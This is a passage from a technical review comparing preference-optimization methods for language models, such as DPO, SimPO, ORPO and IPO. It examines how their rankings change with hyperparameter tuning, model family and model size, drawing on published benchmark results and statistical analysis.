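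*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two newer methods that adjust beta during training. β-DPO changes beta with the quality of the preference pairs, and ε-DPO changes it for each example. Each method adds a new hyperparameter, so they reduce the need for tuning but don't eliminate it.

### SimPO with a beta of 0.1

The term inside $\sigma$ in SimPO's loss is zero when the average log-probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by $\gamma/\beta$. The margin therefore sets $\gamma/\beta$ as the target lead, measured in nats (natural-log units) per token.

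Li used a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, which gives a target of 5 nats per token. Meng and colleagues advise a beta of 2.0 to 2.5 and a margin of 0.5 to 1.5, which gives targets between 0.2 and 0.75. In their own four setups, they used values that gave targets from 0.12 to 0.8.

At a gap of 5 nats, the typical token of the chosen response is $e^5\approx148$ times as probable as that of the rejected one. Even if the model gave every token of the chosen response a probability of 1, the typical token of the rejected response would need a probability of 0.7%. The advised targets correspond to ratios of only 1.2 to 2.1.

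The settings also change which pairs the model learns from. In the gradient that Meng and colleagues derive, each pair's contribution is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta\cdot\text{gap})$. The second factor is the pair's weight:

| Gap (nats per token) | Weight with beta 0.1, margin 0.5 | Weight with beta 2.0, margin 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
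| 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

A pair the model already separates by 2 nats has about 6% of the weight of a pair with no gap under the advised settings, but 92% under Li's. Training with Li's settings therefore keeps widening gaps that are already wide, partly by making the rejected responses less probable, instead of concentrating on the pairs the model gets wrong.

The factor $\beta$ in front also makes the gradient about 23 times smaller at a gap of zero. This probably matters less, because Li used the AdamW optimizer, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels most of any change in their scale.

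Setting the target margin too high can do harm. Meng and colleagues raised it in steps and found that the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first rose and then fell, while the chosen responses became less probable. The settings are therefore a plausible cause of SimPO's poor results on small models, but no one has rerun the experiment with the recommended values, so SimPO might have done badly anyway.

The closest evidence comes from the Qwen2.5 runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues, which also used mathematics problems. The best beta was 20, the highest value they tried, with target gaps of 0.8 nats on the 7B model and 0.05 on the 14B. They tested no target gap above 1. However, their models were larger than the ones on which SimPO failed in Li's experiments, and they used different starting checkpoints and preference data.

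Li gives three reasons for not tuning the losses in the 20-loss sweep: published defaults reflect what practitioners do, separate searches for 20 losses would take too many runs, and tuning would probably not change the finding that no variant beats DPO. The first reason does not apply to SimPO, because the settings Li used, 0.1 and 0.5, are not the values its inventors recommended. The number of runs would also have been manageable. The whole study took about 240 runs and 235 GPU-hours, so at the same average, 24 trials for each of 20 losses would take about 470 GPU-hours and cost some $1,400 at the price Li quotes. The sweep cannot support the third reason, because it tested each loss at only one setting.

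The results therefore show that SimPO does badly on small Qwen models with this beta and margin. They are weak evidence about how it does at those sizes with other settings, and equally weak evidence that size reverses its rank, since Li used the same two values at 7B, where SimPO came first.

### Adding a tuned beta to ORPO and ASFT

Gorbatovski and colleagues measured the effect of tuning beta in ORPO and ASFT, a pointwise method built on the same odds. The original methods have no beta, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. The researchers added one and searched at least six values for each method, in ranges suited to its loss, in most cases with four learning rates from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. They compared the tuned results with those for beta fixed at 1, using the best learning rate for that value.

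Tuning beta on Llama 3.1 8B raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. On the easier task of summarizing Reddit posts with a 3B model, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT.

The paper gives the gains from tuning beta for only two of the eight methods, and no full ranking at a fixed beta, so it only partly shows whether tuning changed the ranks. On the summarization task, subtracting the gains from the final scores gives 83.2% for ORPO and 43.8% for ASFT at a beta of 1. Against the tuned scores of the other six methods, ORPO ranks seventh and ASFT eighth both before and after their own betas are tuned. But tuning shrinks the gap between them from 39.4 points to 3.0, so ASFT, which looked like a failure at a beta of 1, is only slightly worse than the rest once tuned.

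The order probably did change on Llama 3.1 8B, where Gorbatovski and colleagues describe tuned ORPO as the best method overall. A score 3.46 points lower would probably have put ORPO behind both IPO and SimPO, which had length-controlled win rates of 28.2% and 27.7%. ASFT gained more than ORPO but still finished last of the eight methods on Arena-Hard, with 13.5%.

The search covered some methods more thoroughly than others. On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO had seven trials, because the researchers tried only one learning rate and kept the ratio of margin to beta at 0.5. DPO and IPO had 18 each, ORPO had 24, and the pointwise method NCA had 36. In total, the four pairwise methods had 67 trials and the four pointwise methods had 112. The pairwise methods still did better at this size, so the difference in trials cannot explain their lead.

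Gorbatovski and colleagues also checked whether that lead depended on a single lucky configuration. They averaged the length-controlled win rates of each method's three best configurations on the 8B model, and every pairwise method had a higher average than every pointwise one. This supports the difference between the two groups but doesn't establish an order within either group, where the gaps are much smaller.

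### Seventeen algorithms on one model

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published search, with more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. The abstract gives the number of algorithms as 17, but the introduction lists 16 and the table of win rates has 18. All the algorithms started from Gemma models with 2 billion parameters, already trained on the task in question.

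Two of the three experiments used Reddit summarization, one with a learned reward model and the other with a rule-based reward that combined overlap with a human summary and a length penalty. The third used dialogues from Anthropic that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each algorithm had the same tuning budget, a grid of three values for each of three hyperparameters: the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and one specific to the algorithm.

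To select runs, Spangher and colleagues used the reward and the overlap score. They then compared the selected models with the starting model on 200 prompts, with a larger Gemma 7B model as judge:

| Algorithm | Win rate, summarization (%) | Win rate, dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
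| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

(REINFORCE is an older and simpler relative of PPO, and best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled responses.)

Spangher and colleagues name the first five as consistent top performers. With 200 prompts, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 9 points, so the experiment does not distinguish between those five on summarization. IPO was not consistent, since it came 13th of 18 on the dialogues, 18 points behind DPO. Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so its results do not apply directly to the version that trains on a fixed dataset.

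The best settings for at least 13 of the algorithms changed between experiments. For example, the best DPO run on summarization had a KL weight of 0.05 with the rule-based reward and 0.30 with the learned one. Some of this variation may be noise. The best learning rate was usually $10^{-7}$, the lowest in the grid, so lower values might have done better.

Spangher and colleagues report each algorithm's best configuration but no ranking at common or default settings, so their experiment can't show how much an algorithm's rank depended on its hyperparameters. They tested only 2B models from one family, so the experiment also can't show whether tuned rankings transfer to other models. They plan to extend the study to Gemini and Llama.

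### The best of many noisy runs

Tuning brings a bias of its own. Suppose that every configuration of a method is equally good and that scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution. The more configurations a researcher tries, the higher the best score will be:

| Number of runs | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 12 | 1.63 |
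| 24 | 1.95 |
| 48 | 2.23 |

If scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, close to what Li found for DPO across seeds, the best of 24 runs will beat the best of 4 by 1.8 points on average, even if the methods are equally good. In a real search, some configurations are too poor to produce the best score, so this bias is usually smaller.

The ORPO result shows how to allow for the chance gain from trying more settings. The baseline was the best of four learning rates at a beta of 1, and the tuned score was the best of 24 combinations. Chance alone would produce an average gain of up to 0.92 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.8 points, about the standard error of these win rates, chance would explain up to 0.7 points of the 3.46-point gain. Even with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly half of the gain would remain.

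Meng and colleagues searched up to 48 combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO on each model. By the same calculation, the larger search gives SimPO an advantage of at most 0.6 standard deviations, or 1.2 points if the standard deviation is 2 points. SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points in length-controlled win rate across the four setups, so the larger search explains only a minor part of its lead.

The range of values searched in the earlier comparison may matter more. The lowest beta it tried for DPO was 0.01, above the best values that Gorbatovski and colleagues found on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, so DPO might have scored higher if the search had included lower values.

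### A tuning protocol

A researcher who wants to compare methods across models can avoid most of these problems by fixing the procedure in advance:

1. Give every method the same number of trials on every model, and repeat the search on each model instead of carrying the winning values over.
2. Choose the ranges separately for each loss, starting from its inventors' advice. If the best value lies at the end of a range, extend the range and allow every other method the same number of extra trials.
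3. Choose the winning configuration on a selection set that shares no questions with the final benchmark. For GSM8K, this can be a part of the training problems, set aside before anyone builds preference pairs from them.
4. Retrain the winner with several new seeds, and report the average of those runs on the final benchmark.

If configurations are chosen on a separate selection set, one that happened to suit those questions has no such advantage on the test set. A model that came out unusually well because of its training seed will still do well on both sets, so the winning configuration has to be retrained with a new seed. Neither step makes up for unequal tuning budgets, since a method with more trials also has a better chance of finding a setting that really is good.

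Giving every method the same number of trials puts methods with more hyperparameters at a disadvantage. With 24 trials, a researcher can test six betas at four learning rates for DPO, but SimPO also has a margin to tune in the same 24 trials. One solution is to draw 24 random combinations from each method's ranges. The comparison then shows which method does best with 24 trials, and the ranking could change with a different number.

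Tuning five methods on two models, with 24 trials for each pairing, takes 240 runs before any repeats. In the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, one run took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, and all the experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

Searching in two stages takes fewer runs than a full grid. *Pre-DPO* (2025) first fixed the learning rate at $6\times10^{-7}$ and tried seven betas for DPO and 12 combinations of beta and margin for SimPO. It then tried four other learning rates with the two best settings for each method. This took 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO, where a full grid over the same values would have taken 35 and 60. But the first stage can discard a beta that would have done best at a different learning rate.

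## When the base model family changes

Much of the evidence on rankings across model families comes from the 2024 study in which Meng and colleagues introduced SimPO. They compared it with eight older methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, both now old. They tested each family in a Base and an Instruct setup, which gives four rankings. They tuned all eight older methods themselves.

Four of the nine methods need a short description:

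- **RRHF** penalizes the model when the rejected response has a higher average log-probability per token than the chosen one. It adds an SFT loss on the chosen response.
- **SLiC-HF** uses total log-probabilities and requires the chosen response to lead by a fixed margin. It also adds an SFT loss.
- **CPO** is DPO without the reference policy, plus an SFT loss.
- **R-DPO** adds $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ to the term inside $\sigma$ in DPO's loss. If the chosen response is longer, part of the required gap is already there, so the model gains less from learning to prefer long responses.

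Meng and colleagues started ORPO from the same SFT checkpoint as the other methods, and it scored higher than when it started from a base model.

### A stable top three and an unstable middle

These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, with each method's rank in brackets:

| Method | Mistral Base | Llama Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 (1) | 22.0 (1) | 32.1 (1) | 44.7 (1) |
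| R-DPO | 17.4 (2) | 17.6 (3) | 27.3 (2) | 41.1 (2) |
| DPO | 15.1 (3) | 18.2 (2) | 26.8 (3) | 40.3 (3) |
| ORPO | 14.7 (4) | 12.2 (7) | 24.5 (5=) | 28.5 (8) |
| KTO | 13.1 (5) | 14.2 (5) | 24.5 (5=) | 33.1 (5) |
| IPO | 11.8 (6) | 14.4 (4) | 20.3 (9) | 35.6 (4) |
| RRHF | 11.6 (7) | 12.1 (8) | 25.3 (4) | 31.3 (6) |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 (8) | 12.3 (6) | 24.1 (7) | 26.9 (9) |
| CPO | 9.8 (9) | 10.8 (9) | 23.8 (8) | 28.9 (7) |

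The two Base columns give a cleaner comparison of model families because both models trained on the same data. The Instruct columns differ in their preference pairs and the developers' undisclosed earlier training as well as in model family.

Nine methods give 36 pairs to compare. The two Base rankings agree on 30 pairs and disagree on 6, so Kendall's tau is $(30-6)/36\approx0.67$. The two Instruct rankings agree on 27 pairs and disagree on 8, and the remaining pair, KTO and ORPO, is tied on Mistral, so tau is $(27-8)/36\approx0.53$.

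Most of this agreement comes from the top of the table, where SimPO, R-DPO and DPO take the first three places in all four columns. Ranking these three above the other six guarantees agreement on 18 of the 36 pairs. If the order within each group were random, half of the remaining 18 pairs would agree on average, and tau would be about 0.5, which the Instruct rankings hardly exceed. Among the lower six methods alone, tau is 0.33 between the Base setups and −0.13 between the Instruct setups, so on the released models the ranking of those six on Mistral did not help predict their ranking on Llama.

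SimPO's lead over the runner-up ranges from 3.6 to 4.8 points. Each lead is only 1.5 to 2.1 standard errors by the simple standard-error formula. Their average, 4.1 points, is 3.7 standard errors if the four results are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain why SimPO finished first every time. More thorough tuning of SimPO or the choice of judge could still explain it. The order of third and fourth place is less certain, since DPO finished only 0.4 points ahead of ORPO on Mistral Base.

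The key measure for someone choosing a method is regret, the score lost by using the method that won elsewhere instead of the best one on the new model. On this benchmark, a reader who chose SimPO based on either family would have lost no points on the other. Without SimPO, R-DPO would have been the best choice in three of the four setups and 0.6 points behind DPO in the fourth.

Choosing a method from the middle of the table is riskier. A reader whose hardware has limited memory might want ORPO because it needs no reference policy, and on Mistral Base it trails DPO by just 0.4 points. On Llama Base, however, it trails by 6.0 points. In the Instruct setups, the gap grows from 2.3 points on Mistral to 11.8 on Llama. DPO beats ORPO in all four setups, so these pairs count as agreement in tau, but the number of points lost by choosing ORPO depends heavily on the family.

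KTO is an exception, ranking fifth or joint fifth in every column. Someone who needs a method like KTO because they have only labels of good and bad responses could at least have predicted its rank from any one column.

### IPO and ORPO change places

IPO's rank changes the most, from last on Mistral Instruct to fourth on Llama Instruct. ORPO led IPO by 4.2 points on Mistral and trailed it by 7.1 on Llama. These gaps are 2.0 and 3.1 standard errors by the simple formula, so this pair meets the standard for a reordering, though only just on Mistral. None of the other seven reversals between the Instruct setups meets it.

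A search through 36 pairs can produce one such result by chance. But the same two methods also reversed order in the Base setups, and in the same direction, with ORPO leading IPO by 2.9 points on Mistral and trailing it by 2.2 on Llama. Neither gap is significant alone, but they differ by 5.1 points, or 2.1 standard errors. The Base runs used different checkpoints and preference data, so this is partly independent evidence that something about the two families affects these methods differently.

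The SFT term may be part of the reason the rankings differ between Llama and Mistral. Four of the nine methods (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) have one. On Llama, these four took the last four places in both setups. On Mistral, ORPO came fourth in one setup and RRHF came fourth in the other. In a single random ranking, four given methods would fill the last four places with a probability of 1 in 126. That figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern was noticed only after the results were in.

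A test by Gorbatovski and colleagues supports the idea for Llama. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint of Llama 3.1 8B, they trained ORPO with and without its SFT term. Removing the term raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.4% to 24.1%. It also raised the win rate of ASFT, a pointwise method, from 11.4% to 16.4%. They ran this comparison only on Llama, so it does not show whether the term lowers the win rate less on Mistral.

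### Arena-Hard gives another answer

The same trained models rank differently on Arena-Hard. Between the Base setups, tau falls to 0.44. Between the Instruct setups it is −0.28, so more pairs of methods switch order between the two families than keep it. Two unrelated rankings could easily produce a value of −0.28, because tau has a standard deviation of 0.27 for nine methods in random order.

| Method | Mistral Instruct, Arena-Hard (%) | Llama Instruct, Arena-Hard (%) |
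|---|---|---|
| CPO | 22.6 (1) | 28.8 (5) |
| SimPO | 21.0 (2) | 33.8 (1) |
| ORPO | 20.8 (3) | 25.8 (9) |
| SLiC-HF | 18.9 (4) | 26.2 (8) |
| RRHF | 18.1 (5) | 26.5 (6) |
| KTO | 17.9 (6) | 26.4 (7) |
| DPO | 16.3 (7) | 32.6 (3) |
| IPO | 16.2 (8) | 30.5 (4) |
| R-DPO | 16.1 (9) | 33.1 (2) |

R-DPO ranks last on Mistral and second on Llama. ORPO leads it by 4.7 points (1.9 standard errors) on Mistral and trails it by 7.3 points (2.5 standard errors) on Llama. The Mistral gap falls just short of the threshold, but the two gaps differ by 12 points, or 3.2 standard errors, so how ORPO compares with R-DPO appears to depend on the setup.

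Response length probably contributes. Arena-Hard does not adjust for it, and Meng and colleagues found that CPO's responses were on average 50% longer than SimPO's. They suspect that the benchmark favours long responses. If so, a method's ranking on Arena-Hard reflects how much it lengthens a particular model's responses, as well as their quality.

The top three methods are therefore stable when ranked by length-controlled win rate, but not on every measure. On Arena-Hard, CPO scores 1.6 points higher than SimPO on Mistral Instruct but 5.0 points lower on Llama Instruct, so choosing between them based on results from one model would give the worse method for the other.

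### Llama and Mistral with separate tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues, who were not promoting a new method, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the same data and tuned each separately. The best betas and learning rates differed by family. For DPO and IPO, the best learning rate was $10^{-6}$ on Llama and $3\times10^{-7}$ on Mistral. Six of the eight methods did best on Mistral at the lowest rate in the grid, so even lower rates might have worked better for them.

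ORPO led overall on Llama, while IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on Mistral, 24.5%. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led in both families, with 21.5% on Llama and 22.3% on Mistral, so whether the leader changes with the family depends on the benchmark. SimPO's Arena-Hard lead on Llama is too small to mean much, because ORPO scored 20.9% and both scores have intervals of about 2 points either way.

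The ranking of IPO and ORPO again appears to reverse between Mistral and Llama, but in the opposite direction. In the earlier study, ORPO beat IPO on Mistral and lost to it on Llama. In the later study, with separate tuning, IPO did better on Mistral and ORPO probably did better on Llama. But the later study's version of ORPO lacks the SFT term that hurt performance so much on Llama 3.1 8B. IPO's advantage on Llama in the earlier study therefore reflects the version of ORPO used there rather than Llama itself.

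The division between pairwise and pointwise methods was much more consistent across model families. On Mistral, the pairwise methods DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO each beat all four pointwise methods on both AlpacaEval 2 measures and on Arena-Hard. On Llama, the pairwise methods scored 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard, and the pointwise methods scored 13.5% to 17.3%.

There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into a top four and a bottom four, and only one puts the four pairwise methods on top. The researchers' permutation test therefore gives a p-value of $1/70\approx0.014$ on Llama 3.1 8B. Finding the same division on Mistral is good evidence that it transfers between these families. It adds less evidence that the pairwise form causes the division, because both tests use the same eight methods and so include any other differences between them.

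This grouping also fixes the order of 16 of the 28 pairs of methods, which limits how far the rankings can diverge. Tau would average 0.57 even if the order inside each group were random. A reader can use the grouping to narrow the choice to four methods, but would need to test those four on the new model to pick one.

The ranking is less clear on Qwen2.5 7B. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, DPO came first with 30.2%, but the pointwise methods Cal-DPO (29.4%) and ASFT (29.0%) both beat SimPO (28.9%). On GSM8K, SimPO was last of the eight methods at 78.9%, 4 points behind DPO. These results are a reason for caution about Qwen, but they don't isolate the effect of the model family because the task changed too.

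### Three newer families and fixed settings

Afanasyev and Iov (2026) tested more recent models in *SLIME*. Their method, also called SLIME, adds an SFT term to a margin-based loss to keep the chosen response probable, and a penalty when tokens of the rejected response become extremely improbable. They compared it with DPO and SimPO on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. They first ran SFT on each model with a third of UltraFeedback, then trained it on the preference pairs in the rest. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

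Each cell gives the MT-Bench score and then the Arena-Hard win rate against responses from the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.56 / 7.5% | 5.40 / 32.1% | 4.71 / 7.6% |
| DPO | 4.92 / 11.1% | 5.30 / 39.0% | 5.15 / 11.8% |
| SimPO | 4.22 / 7.6% | 5.72 / 25.8% | 5.03 / 0.7% |
| SLIME | 5.49 / 9.7% | 5.93 / 39.8% | 6.15 / 13.1% |

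On MT-Bench, DPO scored higher than SimPO with Llama and Gemma but 0.42 points lower with Qwen. Assuming ratings vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2 points, the Qwen gap is only 1.3 standard errors, because MT-Bench has just 80 questions. On Arena-Hard, which is larger, DPO beat SimPO with all three models.

DPO also scored higher than SLIME on Arena-Hard with Llama as the base model, while SLIME scored higher with Qwen and Gemma. The uncertainty ranges overlap for all three models, and none of the gaps is large enough to show which method is better. SLIME's lead on Gemma also depends on the exponent in its penalty. When the exponent was 2.0 instead of 2.5, SLIME scored 11.2%, below DPO's 11.8%.

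The study has one run per method and model and used the same preference-training settings on all three families, so poor settings could explain some of the differences. Afanasyev and Iov list a margin of 0.2 for SimPO but no beta, so it is hard to judge how far the SimPO runs were from the recommended range. Poor settings could also explain the collapse to 0.7% on Gemma.

The models also differed before the researchers trained them. The pretrained Qwen3 4B scored 5.95 on MT-Bench, against 1.01 for Llama and 3.86 for Gemma. Afanasyev and Iov explain that the Qwen3 checkpoint had already received some instruction tuning, so the change from Llama to Qwen here is partly a change of starting checkpoint. None of the methods improved on Qwen's original score.

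### Copied baselines and winning authors

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* reuses the four setups from the SimPO study. It introduces RMiPO, which keeps SimPO's length-normalized score but sets the margin separately for each preference pair.

The newer paper and the 2024 study both report scores for DPO, SLiC-HF, IPO, KTO, CPO and SimPO. Across four setups and three measures, all 72 scores match to the last published decimal. New training runs would not produce identical scores, so the newer paper's researchers almost certainly copied them, although they write that they tuned every baseline extensively. The matching scores therefore add no evidence about whether the old ranking holds.

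The newer methods do add something, although their scores may also come from earlier papers:

| Method | Mistral Base | Llama Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-DPO | 21.0 | 24.6 | 32.3 | 46.6 |
| β-DPO | 15.7 | 23.5 | 23.6 | 43.4 |
| ε-DPO | 22.0 | 26.0 | 35.6 | 46.4 |
| SimPER | 22.4 | 25.2 | 37.8 | 48.5 |
| RMiPO | 22.3 | 25.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

(Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. α-DPO uses an implicit reference model, and SimPER has no hyperparameters in its loss.)

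β-DPO is the least predictable. In the Instruct setups, it scored 3.2 points below plain DPO on Mistral and 3.1 points above it on Llama. Each gap is less than 1.5 standard errors by the simple formula, and on the raw win rate β-DPO's lead on Llama is only 0.3 points, so this is not an established reordering. In the Base setups, β-DPO beat DPO on both families, by 0.6 points on Mistral and 5.3 on Llama.

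The order also changed on BIG-Bench Hard. SimPO beat DPO by 5.5 points on Mistral Instruct (22.4 to 16.9) but lost by 1.8 on Llama Instruct (26.7 to 28.5). SimPER, which also works without a separate reference model, beat DPO by 5.6 points on Mistral and lost by 0.5 on Llama. The paper gives no standard errors for these scores, and the deficits on Llama are small, so it is safer to conclude only that both methods' large advantage on Mistral disappeared on Llama.

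All three papers that introduce a method find that it performs best overall. SimPO has the highest length-controlled win rate in all four setups in its paper, and SLIME leads in five of the six columns in its paper. RMiPO leads in both Instruct setups and is within 0.8 points of first place in the Base setups. Researchers know their own method best and can keep improving it until it beats the others, and a paper is harder to publish if its new method is outperformed.

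Comparing SimPO with DPO across papers shows how much the study itself can matter:

| Study | Model | SimPO minus DPO, Arena-Hard (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Base | +6.2 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Base | +7.5 |
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Instruct | +4.7 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Instruct | +1.2 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | +2.5 |
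| Afanasyev and Iov | Llama 3.2 3B | −3.5 |
| Afanasyev and Iov | Qwen3 4B | −13.2 |
| Afanasyev and Iov | Gemma 3 4B | −11.1 |

Only the signs of these gaps, not their sizes, can be compared between studies, because the studies use different opponents on Arena-Hard. Within each study, the sign is the same across model families. It changes between studies, which also differ in model size, tuning and training method. SimPO's win on Mistral and loss on Gemma may therefore not be due to the model family, since the two results come from different research groups with different settings. A ranking is better evidence about families when one group tuned and trained every method on both models and did not develop any of the methods itself.

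### Reinforcement learning on Qwen and Llama

Families can also respond differently to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model learns from answers it samples itself, which a program checks and rewards if correct, rather than from a fixed set of preference pairs. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues found that a Qwen2.5 model specialized in mathematics improved substantially even when they assigned the rewards at random, while such rewards often gave Llama 3 models little or no gain. A procedure that raises Qwen's scores may therefore work because of what Qwen learned earlier. The experiment varied the reward and not the preference optimization method, so it does not show whether DPO and SimPO would rank differently in the two families.

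## When the model size changes

Researchers often save compute by comparing methods on a small model and using the winner on a large one. Developers often release a model family in several sizes, so the effect of size should be easier to isolate than the effect of family. Li trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models at four sizes, from 0.5B to 7B, and reports that the ranking at 7B is the reverse of the ranking on the smaller models. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared two sizes in each of two families and found that methods were easier to tell apart on the larger model.

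### From 1.5B to 7B on GSM8K

Li's size comparison is separate from the sweep of 20 losses. It covers SFT, four preference methods (DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO) and three versions of GRPO. All training used GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. SFT used the dataset's solutions, while the preference pairs came from the model's own answers. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$ and beta was 0.1 at every size. That beta is far below the range recommended for SimPO. Li updated all the weights of models up to 3B in the main comparison, but used LoRA at 7B.

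These are the accuracies on GSM8K's test set, in percent:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 |
| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | not run | 81.35 |
| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 |
| SGRPO | 32.45 | 58.00 | not run | not run |

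(SGRPO is the version of GRPO that computes its loss token by token. The other two versions did much worse, and one of them never got above 6%.)

Without SGRPO, the methods rank SFT, IPO, KTO, DPO, SimPO at 1.5B and SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO, SFT at 7B. Of the ten pairs of methods, only IPO and KTO stay in the same order, so Kendall's tau is $(1-9)/10=-0.8$. Two unrelated rankings of five methods would disagree at least this strongly one time in 24.

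Choosing a method by its results at 1.5B would also give up many points at 7B. SFT, the best method at 1.5B, scores 9.4 points below SimPO at 7B. IPO, the best preference method at 1.5B, scores 4.5 points below SimPO at 7B.

In four of the nine reversals, the gaps at both 1.5B and 7B are significant by the simple standard-error formula. These are SFT against DPO, and SimPO against SFT, IPO and KTO. SimPO's reversal with DPO is not among them because, although DPO led by 10.4 points at 1.5B, SimPO's lead at 7B is only 2.0 points, or 1.4 standard errors.

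The 0.5B results add little to this. Four of the five offline methods finished within 0.7 points of each other, and only SimPO was clearly behind. SGRPO rose from below these four at 0.5B to first place at 1.5B, where it beat SFT by 3.6 points. But Li tested the 0.5B models without examples in the prompt and the 1.5B models with eight worked examples, so the rise may not come from size. Li did not run SGRPO on the larger models because each run needed two GPUs.

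The reversal is also specific to the task on which Li trained the models. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, five of the 1.5B models scored between 26.50% and 27.04%. Second and last place were only 0.22 points apart, and each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so SimPO's rise from last on GSM8K to second on MATH, which Li describes as an inversion, could be noise. At 7B, the methods' averages over three general benchmarks differed by at most 0.71 points. Such small differences give little basis for a ranking that could transfer to another model size.

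### Two ways to mark an answer

The accuracies above use strict matching, which accepts only a number written after four hash signs, GSM8K's own answer format. A model can solve a problem and still get no credit because it wrote the answer in an ordinary sentence. The evaluation software also reports a score for flexible extraction, which takes the last number in the response as the answer.

Li gives both scores in an appendix. The 1.5B figures there come from the runs before the seed fault was fixed, but those runs have the same order as the later ones. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent, with the rank in brackets:

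| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 (1) | 55.57 (1) | 76.42 (5) | 80.29 (5) |
| IPO | 52.39 (2) | 52.31 (2) | 81.35 (3) | 83.09 (2) |
| KTO | 51.71 (3) | 51.18 (3) | 80.21 (4) | 82.49 (3) |
| DPO | 51.18 (4) | 49.81 (4) | 83.85 (2) | 84.99 (1) |
| SimPO | 43.44 (5) | 43.06 (5) | 85.82 (1) | 80.97 (4) |

At 1.5B, the ranking of the methods is the same whichever score is used, but at 7B, scoring with flexible extraction moves SimPO from first to fourth and puts DPO first.

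With flexible extraction at both sizes, SFT still falls from first to last, which reverses four pairs. DPO overtakes IPO and KTO, which reverses two more. The other four pairs keep their order: IPO stays ahead of KTO, and SimPO stays behind IPO, KTO and DPO. Tau is therefore

$$\tau=\frac{4-6}{10}=-0.2.$$

Without SFT, four methods and six pairs remain. Four pairs agree and two disagree, so

$$\tau=\frac{4-2}{6}\approx0.33.$$

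With strict matching, the same four methods give $(1-5)/6\approx-0.67$. So among the preference methods alone, changing how the software extracts the answer turns a mostly reversed ranking into a mostly preserved one. Four methods are too few for either value to show much about how rankings behave in general. But SimPO's rise from last to first, the most striking part of Li's result, appears with only one of the two scores.

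Flexible extraction also leaves fewer reversals that are clearly larger than noise. Of the four found with strict matching, only the one between SFT and DPO remains. SFT leads DPO by 5.8 points at 1.5B and trails it by 4.7 points at 7B, and each gap is about three standard errors.

This does not make the flexible score the correct one. SimPO's strict score at 7B is 4.9 points higher than its flexible score, a difference of 64 problems. A correct answer that ends in the right format gets credit under both scores, so good formatting alone can't explain the difference. On at least 64 problems, the SimPO model must have written the right number after the marker and then a different number, which flexible extraction picked up and counted as wrong. For SFT, the flexible score is higher, and on at least 51 problems the last number was right but the strict rule did not accept the answer.

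A fairer score would give credit for a problem if either rule finds the right answer. Li does not publish that score, but it is at least as high as the higher of the two published scores. At 7B, those minimums are 85.8 for SimPO, 85.0 for DPO, 83.1 for IPO, 82.5 for KTO and 80.3 for SFT. That restores the strict order, but SimPO's lead over SFT falls from 9.4 to 5.5 points, and its lead over DPO falls to 0.8 points, well within the noise. The evidence therefore supports a large improvement for SimPO between 1.5B and 7B, but leaves open whether SimPO beats SFT at 7B and whether it is the best method there.

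Li attributes the reversal to formatting, arguing that 7B models are capable enough for formatting to decide the ranking and that methods without a reference policy learn formatting better. Li orders the methods by how much they rely on the reference policy, from SimPO through DPO and IPO to KTO, and notes that the difference between strict and flexible scores follows the same order. But DPO, IPO and KTO all measure the model against the same frozen copy, and it is not clear in what sense KTO relies on that copy more than DPO does. Only SimPO has no reference policy, and at 3B it had the worst formatting of the three trained models for which Li reports both scores.

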